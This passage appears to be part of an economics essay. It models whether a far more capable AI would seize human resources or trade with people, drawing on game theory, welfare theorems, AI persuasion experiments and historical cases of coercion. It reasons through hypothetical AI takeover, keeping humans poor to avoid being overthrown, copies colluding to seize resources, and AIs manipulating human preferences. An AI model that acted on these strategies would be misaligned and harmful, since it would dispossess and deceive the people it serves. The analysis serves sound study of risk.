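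In the long run, a tax also can't exceed what people produce beyond their own needs. Olson says hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little above subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. If machines drove down the value of human work, people's taxable surplus could disappear.

This undermines one of Thompson's main conclusions, that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient. If people can't punish or flee, even a perfectly patient AI will take everything when it has a better use for it. His argument holds only while people are worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them.

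The AI also needn't treat everyone alike. Olson's short-sighted ruler decides asset by asset whether to tax or seize, and an AI could tax the miners while driving farmers off land that suited solar panels. Thompson's second game treats humanity as a single player that responds to a full seizure, but real miners might do nothing when the farmers are driven off. Olson's theory predicts this for large populations, since someone who helps to resist puts in all of their own effort and gets perhaps a millionth of the benefit.

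This problem is worst for punishment, which people have to organise together. Fleeing and refusing to produce need less coordination, because farmers who expect to lose their crop have their own reason to leave or stop planting. But neither response protects people whose land the AI wants for itself.

### Reasons to keep people poor

An AI that taxed people might still prefer them to be poor. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, objects to Olson's theory that development can help a ruler's subjects to overthrow him. In Robinson's model, a ruling group decides how much to spend on public goods such as roads. More spending raises output, but it also raises the chance that another group takes power. When the other group would want power, the rulers spend up to the point where

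θ × (extra output) = 1 + λ × (extra chance of losing power) × (value of keeping power)

where θ is their share of output and 1 is the cost of another unit of spending. An Olson-style ruler ignores the last term. More patient rulers give it more weight, and a larger share makes power more worth keeping, so either can lead to less investment.

The same could happen with an AI. Suppose it could collect 40 a year from educated, well-equipped people, but each year they would have a 10 per cent chance of regaining control and ending its income. If it kept them poor, it would collect 25 a year with no such risk. With a discount factor of 0.5, letting people prosper is worth 73 to the AI and keeping them poor is worth 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 211 and 250, and seizing everything is worth only 190 (with S and s as before), so the more patient AI would keep people poor.

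Robinson also finds that natural resources make rulers more predatory, because they make holding power more valuable without making public investment more productive. Power stations and mines that an AI could run without people would have a similar effect. Robinson's argument applies to an AI that is strong enough to rule but could still be overthrown, unlike Thompson's AI, which nobody can ever overthrow.

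### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth game, the AI meets people only once, so it has no stake in their future. He adapts the game from Peter Leeson's 2007 work on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. People move first, producing either a surplus or only enough to live on. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. If they have no surplus, they can trade only on credit, with the AI paying first and people making the zinc afterwards. If they break their promise, the AI takes what little they have.

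These illustrative payoffs for the AI follow Thompson's ranking:

| | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People produce a surplus | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| People produce only enough to live on | 5 | 30, after a delay | 20 |

People know the AI would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI then pays in advance if 30λ is at least 20, or λ is at least two thirds, where λ is now its discount factor between payment and delivery. Otherwise it leaves people alone. People who are paid in advance deliver, because they already have the payment and would only lose more by breaking the agreement.

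Thompson's own payoffs seem to contradict his claim that people do worse in each successive game. People get their best possible payoff with credit, as they did with ordinary trade in the first game, and even an AI that ignores them leaves them better off than a thief would. On these numbers, people would do better with an AI that has no stake in their future than with one that taxes them forever.

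This odd result arises because the game doesn't let the AI take back its payment or force people to work. The first restriction best fits payments that people can eat or hide before the AI returns. But an AI that can return to collect a debt can presumably also return to punish people who miss a quota. If forced work yielded 60 on delivery and required 10 now for guards, it would be worth 44 to the AI with λ at 0.9, compared with 27 for trading on credit. Force becomes less attractive if the producers are scattered or if the AI can't tell how hard they are trying.

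Thompson treats slavery as a variant of the third game. He argues that a patient AI would feed, heal and educate its slaves if this raised their output, and would avoid torture to the extent that it lowered output. This argument rules out cruelty only when it lowers output, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, threats make people work harder.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything people have but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm was greater. But they would have nothing to pay with, since the AI wants nothing they have. If it did want something, it might be able to take it. People could still offer future work, but the AI would have to need it.

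### An AI that can't trust its own agents

Thompson's later games all begin with an AI that already has overwhelming power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether an AI would want to acquire such power. He starts from the jungle model, where an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible takes everything if it is the strongest agent.

Gans then makes strength something that the AI has to pay for. An AI of strength y can take F(y), the resources of everyone weaker than y, and it costs c(y) to become that strong. The AI therefore chooses y to maximise its income from

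F(y) − c(y)

If each increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, the AI will keep getting stronger until it reaches the maximum. It can only use resources it has already taken from weaker people, so the first increase must require none. It might achieve that increase through persuasion or trade.

So far this supports the pessimists, but Gans adds two assumptions about how an AI gets stronger. The first is that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, since specialists learn faster. The second is that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources too. The paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It would switch on research AIs instead, because they couldn't take anything from it and wouldn't switch on a power specialist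 that could take their own resources. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and gets its metal by trade.

Gans argues that even a specialist given the goal of serving the paperclip AI would go on accumulating power and using resources that the paperclip AI wanted. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished the job, or that nobody would need it again. He leaves open whether an AI could change itself as it learned and still keep its original goals. If it could, he says, the danger returns.

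Copying itself may be an even simpler way for the paperclip AI to avoid the control problem. By Gans's definition, an agent has a control problem only if the AI it switches on has different interests. An exact copy would have the same goal, so thousands of copies could work together to seize resources, provided their goals didn't drift. Gans's result also covers only what AIs would choose, so a person could still switch on a power-seeking AI, by mistake or on purpose. Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming that his AI can control its agents.

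An AI that restrains itself in this way could still make people worse off, even if it never takes anything, so Gans's conclusion that it can't is too strong. In the first section's example, B lost most of its gains from trade because trader C sold the same good. A paperclip AI that bought up metal would likewise raise the price for everyone else who needed it.

### A law that AIs need for themselves

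If there were many AIs, they would need some way to settle disputes with one another. In *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, Gans calls AIs that check other AIs our greatest hope and says we need institutions that would allow this. The economist Robin Hanson relied on a similar idea in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering people who thought the most important thing was to give future robots the right values.

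Hanson compares living among far more capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and protection from theft, and pay little attention to surveys of the locals' values. He argues that if AIs kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer ran.

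In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson notes that interest rates have long been high and that typical wages are far above subsistence. Modest savings now could therefore keep many people's descendants alive if their property is secure later. This answers the problem of starvation in a market, but only for people who can save before their work loses its value.

In Hanson's argument, AIs have a reason to respect property that doesn't depend on what people produce. Suppose that people own 1 per cent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs would gain 1 per cent of all wealth by taking the human share. If doing so raised the probability of losing their own property to one another by x, they would lose 99x per cent on average, so they would come out ahead only if x was below about 1 per cent. Owning little would help to protect people here, whereas in Thompson's third game it would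 give the AI less reason to keep them productive.

But x could be very small if, as in thezvi's objection to Assadi, AIs respected only one another's property. It would be harder for AIs to exclude humans if both owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same contracts, because a court that cancelled the human claims might also disrupt AI claims. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues for letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people, to make them less likely to attack. Those rights would also give AIs more reason to keep the courts working, though not necessarily for humans.

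One of Hanson's readers objected that if engineers could make AIs obey the law, they could give them other good values too. This need not defeat Hanson's argument, which requires AIs to need the law but not to care about it. Another reader pointed out that the law must be able to stop any single power from taking over, and expected this to work only if many AIs competed with each other. A single dominant AI would have no equals to settle disputes with, so it would not need property law for itself. People's fate would then depend on whether it valued what they could make more than what it could do with their land.

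## When an AI can change what people want

Thompson's AI taxes people or trades with them, and Hanson's AIs share a legal system with them, but both arguments assume that people's wants stay the same. An AI that could change those wants might not need threats, taxes or laws, because people would agree to terms they would once have refused. A robbed trader is worse off by its own standards, but this kind of persuasion changes those standards, so it is harder to detect in a market model than theft.

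The earlier trading example, with owners A and B, shows how this works in a competitive market. A still starts with 8 units of x and 2 of y, B starts with 2 of x and 8 of y, and each normally spends half its income on each good. Suppose A persuades B to spend more of its income on x, the good A sells.

| Share of B's income spent on x | Price of x (y costs 1) | A holds | B holds | A's utility | B's utility by its original tastes |
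|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.00 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 |
| 75 per cent | 1.56 | (4.6, 7.2) | (5.4, 2.8) | 33.5 | 14.9 |
| 100 per cent | 2.25 | (4.4, 10) | (5.6, 0) | 44.4 | 0 |

B makes every purchase willingly and always gains from trade when judged by its new tastes. But in the last two rows, B would have been better off by its original tastes if it had kept its endowment, which gave it a utility of 16.

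Whether the outcome is efficient also depends on whether we judge it by B's original or new tastes. In the last row, B wants only x and A holds all the y, so by B's new tastes neither can gain without the other losing. The outcome is wasteful by B's original tastes, because both would be better off if A held 6.7 units of each good and B held 3.3.

### Parents and five-year-olds

Kulveit thinks that very capable AIs may find human preferences easy to change, and he compares people to five-year-olds. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants. They sometimes use coercion or manipulation, but often they just point out consequences, work out where the child's wants would lead, or introduce the child to something new. The child also knows much less than adults, so they could easily exploit it in a trade. It takes its wider beliefs from its parents as well, so one with Christian parents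 probably believes in God. Adults dealing with far more capable AIs might likewise have preferences that are easy to influence and not particularly self-interested, and they might get their ideologies from machines.

Parents shape what their children want, but most parents want their children to do well, and children can reject what they were taught when they grow up. An AI that changes what people want might not care how well they do, and they might not be able to reject its influence later. Still, changing someone's preferences isn't always harmful. Many adults are glad that their parents taught them to like vegetables.

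The law protects children from some kinds of influence. Kulveit's example is that adults may try to change what a child likes to eat, but may not try to change the child's sexual preferences for their own advantage. One reader doubted that any law forbids the latter, and another pointed to bans on conversion therapy. Kulveit suggests that adults might come to need similar laws to protect their minds from certain kinds of interference, though he isn't sure this would work. If societies did adopt such laws, he says, economists could no longer start from classical liberal assumptions, just as they couldn't for an economy of children under ten. A third reader was less worried about this, because liberal societies already restrict addictive products while leaving people free in most other ways.

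Such a law would have to specify which influences it forbids. Welfare economics might help, since it already deals with harmful side effects of trade.

### The first welfare theorem with manipulation included

In April 2026, Perrier restated the first welfare theorem, by which competitive equilibria are efficient, for an economy where AIs choose for people and influence them. The restatement begins with the question of whose welfare counts. Humans always count. Every AI system gets one of four labels before trade begins:

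- A tool has no welfare and makes no choices of its own.
- A delegate chooses on behalf of somebody else, its principal, and has no welfare of its own in the model.
- An agent counts because it directs its own economic activity.
- A welfare subject counts because it may be conscious or able to feel.

Perrier doesn't claim that any existing system belongs in the last two groups. An AI can be powerful in the market even if its welfare doesn't count. Which group an AI belongs to affects which outcomes are efficient. For example, switching off an AI to heat a house is an improvement if the AI is a tool, but may not be if it is a welfare subject.

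The welfare of anyone who counts is

Wᵢ(xᵢ, rᵢ, s)

where xᵢ is the person's goods, rᵢ is their rights over their own choices, and s is the state of the institutions that govern such things as delegation, manipulation and liability. Perrier gives two reasons for including rights. People value being free to choose, and satisfying a preference that somebody else induced isn't worth as much as satisfying one's own.

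A delegate's aims may differ from its principal's. If the delegate's objective is U and the principal's welfare is W, measured on the same scale, the divergence is D = U − W. Perrier shows that the principal's loss from letting the delegate choose is at most twice the largest absolute value of D. Suppose one phone is worth 10 to a buyer and another is worth 7. If an AI shopper's scores are always within 1 of the buyer's, it scores the first phone at least 9 and the second at most 8, so it picks the right one. If its scores can be off by 2, it may pick the wrong phone, and the buyer would then lose 3, which is below the limit of 4.

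Errors like this can also affect people who don't use a delegate. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI shoppers' mistakes cancel out if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average zero. If the AIs all favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices may stop reflecting what people want. A persuader could therefore target the systems that shop for people instead of trying to change people's minds.

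In the theorem, manipulation is an externality, a side effect that nobody pays for, such as smoke from a factory. It works by affecting people's attention, their beliefs or how their preferences form. In one of Perrier's examples, an AI company sells a service cheaply while shaping its customers' tastes. Supply of the service matches demand, but the customers may still be worse off.

### Seven conditions and a familiar proof

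By the restated theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient for everyone who counts if:

1. Every entity has its label before trade begins, or a fixed procedure supplies it.
2. Every right that matters for welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
3. Each delegate either shares its principal's aims or faces a charge that leads it to choose what the principal would have chosen.
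4. Nobody can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying compensation or facing some form of governance.
5. Prices or institutions take account of each product's origin, quality, liability and alignment.
6. Everyone takes prices as given, everyone who counts chooses the best they can afford, and the resources that tools use don't vary.
7. Everyone who counts always wants a little more of something that has a price, and small changes in what they have never cause a jump in their welfare.

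The proof is the classical one with rights added to the list of goods, as Perrier acknowledges. Under the same institutions, any alternative that made someone better off and nobody worse off would cost more in total at the equilibrium prices. AIs that don't count can't offset the extra cost, because tools use the same resources as before and delegates' spending is already in their principals' budgets. But in equilibrium the economy already produces the most valuable output it can at those prices, so no feasible alternative can cost more. If all AIs are tools, rights never vary, buyers can verify everything and only humans count, the result is the classical theorem.

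### Does the restatement add anything?

The proof never uses the fourth condition, which is about manipulation. Each person's welfare function is fixed from the start, so nobody in the model can alter it. The fourth condition helps ensure that people choose what is best for them, but the sixth condition already assumes that they do.

In the trading example, suppose A persuades B to buy more x, but B's welfare is still x times y. B then no longer chooses what is best for itself, so the sixth condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. If B's new tastes determine its welfare instead, the condition holds and the outcome is efficient. The most important question about persuasion is which of these descriptions is right, and the theorem gives no way to decide.

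The third condition is also nearly circular, since it requires a charge that makes delegates choose correctly. The theorem compares only allocations under the same institutions, so it can't be used to show that a strict law against manipulation is better than a weak one. It also sets no minimum standard for governance.

So the theorem mostly amounts to the claim that markets are efficient once somebody has priced or governed every failure. Perrier accepts that delegation, manipulation and poor verification are familiar market failures, but replies that AI makes them much more common. Delegates become cheap to hire, engineers can target people's preferences directly, and machines produce claims faster than anyone can check them. On this reading, the theorem is a useful checklist for finding what has gone wrong, although a failed condition only removes the guarantee of efficiency, and the outcome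 may still be efficient.

The problem is harder to fix when an AI can change what people want. As one remedy, Perrier considers charging the persuader, A, for the effect on B's welfare. To set the charge, a regulator would have to measure B's loss by tastes that B no longer has.

### Persuasion between a transfer and a sale

A companion paper from June 2026 covers the second welfare theorem, under which a government can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs in an economy with superintelligent AI, but does not claim that they are sufficient.

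If no quantity of goods would make up for losing a right, a transfer of wealth can't replace that right, so the law has to assign or protect it directly.

Another is that nobody may manipulate preferences between the transfer and trade. Suppose a government moves 2 units of each good from A to B, expecting B to have 7 units of each after trading, for a utility of 49. Before the market opens, A persuades B to spend three quarters of its income on x. B then ends up with 7 units of x but only 4.4 of y, and its utility by its original tastes is 30.6. A's utility is 16.9 instead of 9. A has undone much of the transfer's effect, even though the transfer went through in full.

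Perrier makes an exception for preference changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information, and for changes that leave the person still content with the planned bundle. The earlier paper has no such exception, but one is needed because otherwise a doctor who told patients something true would count as a manipulator. But Perrier limits the exception to "admissible" learning without defining what makes learning admissible.

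A third condition is about AIs whose choices fit no single set of preferences. Perrier argues that institutions would need a stable rule for deciding which of such an AI's preferences count in each situation. The same problem arises when persuasion has changed a person's tastes.

### Advertising judged by two sets of tastes

Economists have argued about this problem in advertising. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman assumed that advertising changes people's tastes, and judged its results by their tastes both before and after it. They found that firms with market power tend to advertise too much by either standard.

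To see why, take a firm that sells q units at price p, with a cost of c per unit. If it spends a little more on advertising, Δa, its sales rise by Δq and its price by Δp. Approximately,

change in profit = (p − c)Δq + qΔp − Δa

change in total welfare = (p − c)Δq − Δa

The higher price doesn't appear in the second line because it only moves money from existing buyers to the firm. A profit-maximising firm advertises until the first line is zero, where the second line equals −qΔp. The last bit of advertising therefore reduces welfare whenever it raises the price.

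Suppose the firm sells 100 units at 10 each and a unit costs 6 to make. A further advertisement costs 14, sells one more unit and lets the firm charge 0.10 more. The firm roughly breaks even, gaining 4 from the extra sale and 10 from buyers paying the higher price. Society spends 14 to gain 4. This calculation values the extra unit at its price, which reflects people's tastes after the advertisement. By their earlier tastes the unit was worth less, so the loss is larger.

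This method is attractive because nobody has to decide which tastes are the real ones when both lead to the same verdict. But the result applies only to the last bit of advertising, and the two verdicts sometimes differ, as they do for B when it spends all its income on x.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy replied in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993) that there is no need to assume that tastes change. They treated advertisements as goods that people can like or dislike, and that can make the advertised product more enjoyable. Someone may enjoy a watch more because advertising has made it prestigious, and on this view the extra enjoyment is a real benefit that Dixit and Norman left out. People who dislike advertisements will watch them only if they get something in return, such as free television. A market may then supply too much or too little advertising.

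On this account, B had the same preferences all along, over x, y and A's messages, and its new enthusiasm for x counts as a gain. That seems right if B would have chosen to hear the messages knowing what they would do, but not if B would have refused. The approach also infers people's welfare from their choices, so it has trouble identifying the harm from a message that convinces people it has helped them.

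### Sour grapes and indoctrination

Tastes can also change without anyone trying to change them. Richter and Rubinstein study economies in which a shared bias adjusts people's preferences until what they want matches what is available. The bias plays a role similar to that of prices in a market. They compare this to Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

In one of their examples, the first of two people values house 1 at 4 and house 2 at 3, and the second values them at 3 and 1, so both want house 1. If fashion doubles the weight that everybody puts on house 2, the first person values it at 6 and the second at 2. The first then takes house 2 and the second is happy with house 1, without either having paid or threatened the other.

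They also study trade at fixed prices, where the bias, instead of price changes, balances supply and demand. Suppose a law fixes the price of x at 3 and the price of y at 1. A and B then want 20 units of y between them, but there are only 10. If a bias triples the weight that both put on x relative to y, their demands match the supply exactly. A gets 6.5 units of each good and B gets 3.5.

This outcome is efficient by both the biased and the original tastes. But B's utility by its original tastes fell from 16 before trading to 12.25, so B would not have traded voluntarily if it had judged by those tastes. Richter and Rubinstein prove that biased trade at fixed prices is always efficient by the original tastes, and they give an example in which one trader would have been better off keeping its endowment.

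In the earlier table, where A persuaded only B, the result was inefficient when judged by B's original tastes because B's trade-offs had changed and A's hadn't. A bias that affects everyone equally doesn't create this inefficiency, so economists might find it harder to detect an AI that shifted a whole society's tastes in one direction than one that targeted individuals.

In Richter and Rubinstein's model, indoctrination limits what people are willing to consider but doesn't change their tastes. Everyone agrees on how the alternatives rank by their benefit to society. People will give up what they have only for something that they like better and that is at least as good for society. An allocation is stable if nobody can find such an alternative.

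Every efficient allocation in their basic model can be stable under some ranking, but so can many bad ones. When there are more jobs than people, there is always a ranking under which somebody stays in a job they dislike while one they would prefer is empty, because they believe leaving would harm society. If everyone must adopt the same position, any position can be stable, even one they all dislike, provided they believe every other position would be worse for society. So an AI might be able to keep what it has without changing anybody's tastes, just by convincing people that asking for more would be wrong.

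### AI against debaters and canvassers

These models assume that someone or something can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current AI does this, using four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

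The researchers tried hard to find people who could match the AI. Every group in the table except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
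| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

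The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect.

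The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the fourth experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

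The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, and little was at stake for them. Friends, doctors, experienced negotiators or people speaking face to face might persuade better than the humans in the study did. The ban on pasting in prepared text may also have slowed the humans down. These conditions differ greatly from those in Kulveit's family, where one side is far more capable and the influence lasts for years. Little of the effect of a single conversation seems to remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it. People who talk to the same AI every day would be closer to the child's position.

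### True information and manipulation

Suppose A tells B that x lasts twice as long as B thought. If this is true, B may sensibly buy more x, and A has helped B get what B already wanted. If it is false, B changes its spending in the same way and loses. If it is true but A withholds the fact that x is dangerous, B may also lose, even though A has said nothing false. So neither a change in B's choices nor the accuracy of A's statements shows whether A manipulated B.

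A better test is whether B would still make the purchase if it knew everything relevant that A knows, including why A chose to mention some facts and not others. This fits the definition that counts persuasion as power when it leads someone to act against their own interest. The test doesn't cover persuasion that changes what people ultimately care about and not just what they believe.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones in the persuaders' messages. Both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. The researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so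 these associations may not be causal. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

The study can't show whether the accurate claims were a fair selection of the evidence, which is doubtful because every persuader had a side to argue. It also didn't measure whether people moved towards their own interests or away from them. The donations could be read either way. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and someone who cares about children and didn't know those facts would be acting on their own values by giving more. Someone else might have given under the pressure of the moment and regretted it. The follow-up doesn't settle this, because a person who gave nothing the second time might have forgotten the facts or regretted the first gift. Dixit and Norman compared two sets of tastes, but anyone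 judging the effect on these donors would have to choose among three: their tastes before the conversation, just after it and months later.

These results bear on Kulveit's idea of protecting minds by law. If true claims persuade about as well as false ones, a ban on falsehoods would do little to reduce AI's influence, though it should make that influence less harmful. A limit on the speed and length of AI messages did reduce the AI's persuasiveness to that of expert humans. But it would also slow down an AI giving honest advice, and it wouldn't affect which side the AI takes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build these systems can choose which positions their models argue for, which would give the companies influence even if everybody had equal access.

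## What history and experiments show about taking and trading

In the models of force, a strong agent's choice between taking and trading depends on what it would lose in a seizure, how much it wants the weaker side's future output, and whether anyone can enforce an agreement. People have often faced this choice, and economists have studied it in historical records and laboratory experiments.

### Land in North America

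European settlers arrived in North America with royal charters to land that Native American tribes already controlled. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney used game theory to explain why the two sides sometimes negotiated and sometimes fought. According to Truth on the Market's summary of the same name, they started from the choice each side faced, which was to press its claim or give it up. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* reports their conclusion that the outcome depended on how much the two sides would have to give up to raid compared with trading. If one side got better weapons, for instance, it would give up less by fighting, so violence became more likely.

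Trade between Europeans and Native Americans was common at first. An article from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that the fur trade was profitable, war was costly, and cooperation was much more common than violence in the first half of the nineteenth century. It cites Anderson and McChesney for the claim that Europeans in Thomas Jefferson's time got land mainly by negotiation. By the twentieth century, buyers had paid some $800 million for Native American land. The fur trade gave Europeans a reason to keep their partners alive and working, as in Thompson's argument about AI, but someone who wanted to farm the land had no such reason.

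Wars became more frequent after the Civil War. According to a review from the Independent Institute, a book by Anderson attributes this mainly to the standing army, which needed someone to fight. A standing army also makes each war cheaper for the settlers who want it, because taxpayers elsewhere already pay the soldiers.

Cheaper fighting can prevent a sale. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives there. The settlers think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost them 30. Fighting is then worth 60 to them, so they will pay at most 40 for the land. The tribe thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the land in a war that would cost it 20, so fighting is worth 28 to it. Both sides prefer a sale at any price between 28 and 40. But if better weapons cut the settlers' cost to 5, they will pay no more than 15, so the tribe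 will fight.

This war happens because the two sides disagree about who would win. If the tribe also put the settlers' chances at 90 per cent, it would expect to lose 14 by fighting and would give up the land for nothing. So when one side is obviously stronger, there may be less fighting, but the weaker side may also get much worse terms.

Even a sale at 40 leaves the tribe 20 worse off than if the settlers had left it alone. Wood (1992) studied treaties between tribes and the US government in *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis, and concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. Many of the purchases therefore fail the test of voluntary participation, so the $800 million is weak evidence that the strong preferred trade to force.

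*Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020), which builds on Anderson and McChesney's work, also argues that relations that avoided open war could still be violent and coercive. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (2022) criticizes standard histories that explain American growth by abundant land and secure property rights but hardly discuss how the land became available. These histories record ownership only after the seizure, the same mistake one could make with A and B in the jungle.

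### Credit in west central Africa

In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen travelled inland from the coast of what is now Angola to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. Leeson studied their dealings with villages in *Trading with Bandits* (2007), using reports by about 20 European travellers. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. Middlemen controlled the supply of guns, most villages had no defences, and villagers could not easily chase a caravan that had robbed them. No government had authority over both sides.

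Caravans robbed villages, but a large trade developed anyway. By the end of the century, legitimate exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth nearly $4 million a year. Leeson argues that trade was possible because villagers kept little worth stealing and had caravans pay them in advance. Thompson adapted this explanation for AI.

Ivory, rubber and wax suited this arrangement because they stayed in the forest until somebody collected them. Villagers repaid their debts slowly, sometimes over years, which kept their stocks low. In return they asked for goods like alcohol, tobacco and cloth, most of which they could use up before the caravan came back. A caravan that had lent to a village also had a reason to protect its debtors from other caravans.

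Credit gave little protection against caravans that wanted slaves, because villagers could not hide people or livestock. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century but mentioned it often in the second, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Enforcement could also be brutal. When one chief failed to repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats.

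Villages with wealth they couldn't hide demanded tribute before they would trade, and used it to make up for losses to caravans that raided them. Suppose a caravan can steal goods worth 60 now or trade on credit for goods worth 100 later. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.5 values the later goods at only 50, so it steals. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 90, so it will pay up to 30 in tribute for permission to trade. If a raid costs the village 80 and one caravan in four is a raider, the village needs about 27 from each of the others to break even, which they will pay. If one in three is a raider, it needs 40 from each, which is more than they will pay.

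Villagers also had some power besides withholding goods. A chief might control the only canoe at a river crossing, or refuse to provide guides. Competition among caravans also helped villagers. One traveller complained that people with plenty of cloth from the coast either would not sell or asked more than he could afford. Leeson thinks a caravan with a monopoly could have held villagers close to subsistence.

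This is good evidence that trade can survive a large difference in strength without a state, but much weaker evidence about how often it does. Leeson doesn't compare the number of raids with the number of peaceful visits, and travellers couldn't have described trade in villages that raiders had already destroyed. Lenders also have ordinary reasons to give credit, such as a supplier's need for money before a hunt. The change after the end of the legal slave trade supports Leeson's explanation, but the growing trade in ivory and rubber might have increased lending anyway.

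The caravans could seize goods easily but gained little by it, because the valuable goods did not exist until villagers had worked to produce them. Land and sunlight are more like the slaves and cattle, because they exist whether or not a buyer has paid their owners.

### Criminal penalties for British workers

In nineteenth-century Britain, the state's enforcement of contracts could favour the stronger side. Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime under Master and Servant law. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, examined how prosecutions responded when the prices of industrial products changed for reasons outside the local labour market. They found that higher demand in the textile, iron and coal industries led to more prosecutions.

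Suppose a worker has agreed to a wage of 10 a week and has 20 weeks left to serve. A boom raises the going wage to 14. The worker could gain 80 by leaving, and the employer would lose 80 by hiring a replacement. The employer therefore benefits from prosecuting if a court case costs less than 80 and brings the worker back. In a slump, the worker has no better job to leave for. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model produces this pattern when a labour shortage raises the value of output more than it improves workers' alternatives.

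Naidu and Yuchtman also found that after Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where there had been more prosecutions. This suggests that the threat of prosecution had held wages down. However, part of the increase may have compensated workers for a loss of security. An employer who promises a steady wage loses money in a slump and needs workers to stay in a boom, so both sides might agree to a wage that is steadier but lower on average. Counties with many prosecutions may also have differed in other ways, which makes this comparison less convincing than the one based on price changes.

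The British case is evidence against the idea that people are safe as long as their work remains valuable. Employers threatened workers with prison because they needed their labour. The workers had agreed to their contracts and the courts were working, so a market model could easily have represented the arrangement as voluntary exchange.

### Forced labour in Peru

The Spanish government used force on a larger scale. From 1573 to 1812, it required over 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send one seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. This system, the mita, supplied about 17,500 conscripts at a time. Communities that could not supply enough men had to pay for hired workers instead.

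Free workers had mined the silver in the 1550s. Then epidemics killed so many people that labour became scarce and wages rose, and the government turned to force. According to Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, forced labour required administrators and enforcement, and the government had to compensate men for journeys of up to 1,000 kilometres each way. It also risked destroying the indigenous population, as earlier Spanish mining had done in the Caribbean. Spanish officials limited these problems by drafting men only from districts that were fairly near the mines and high enough that people were used to the altitude.

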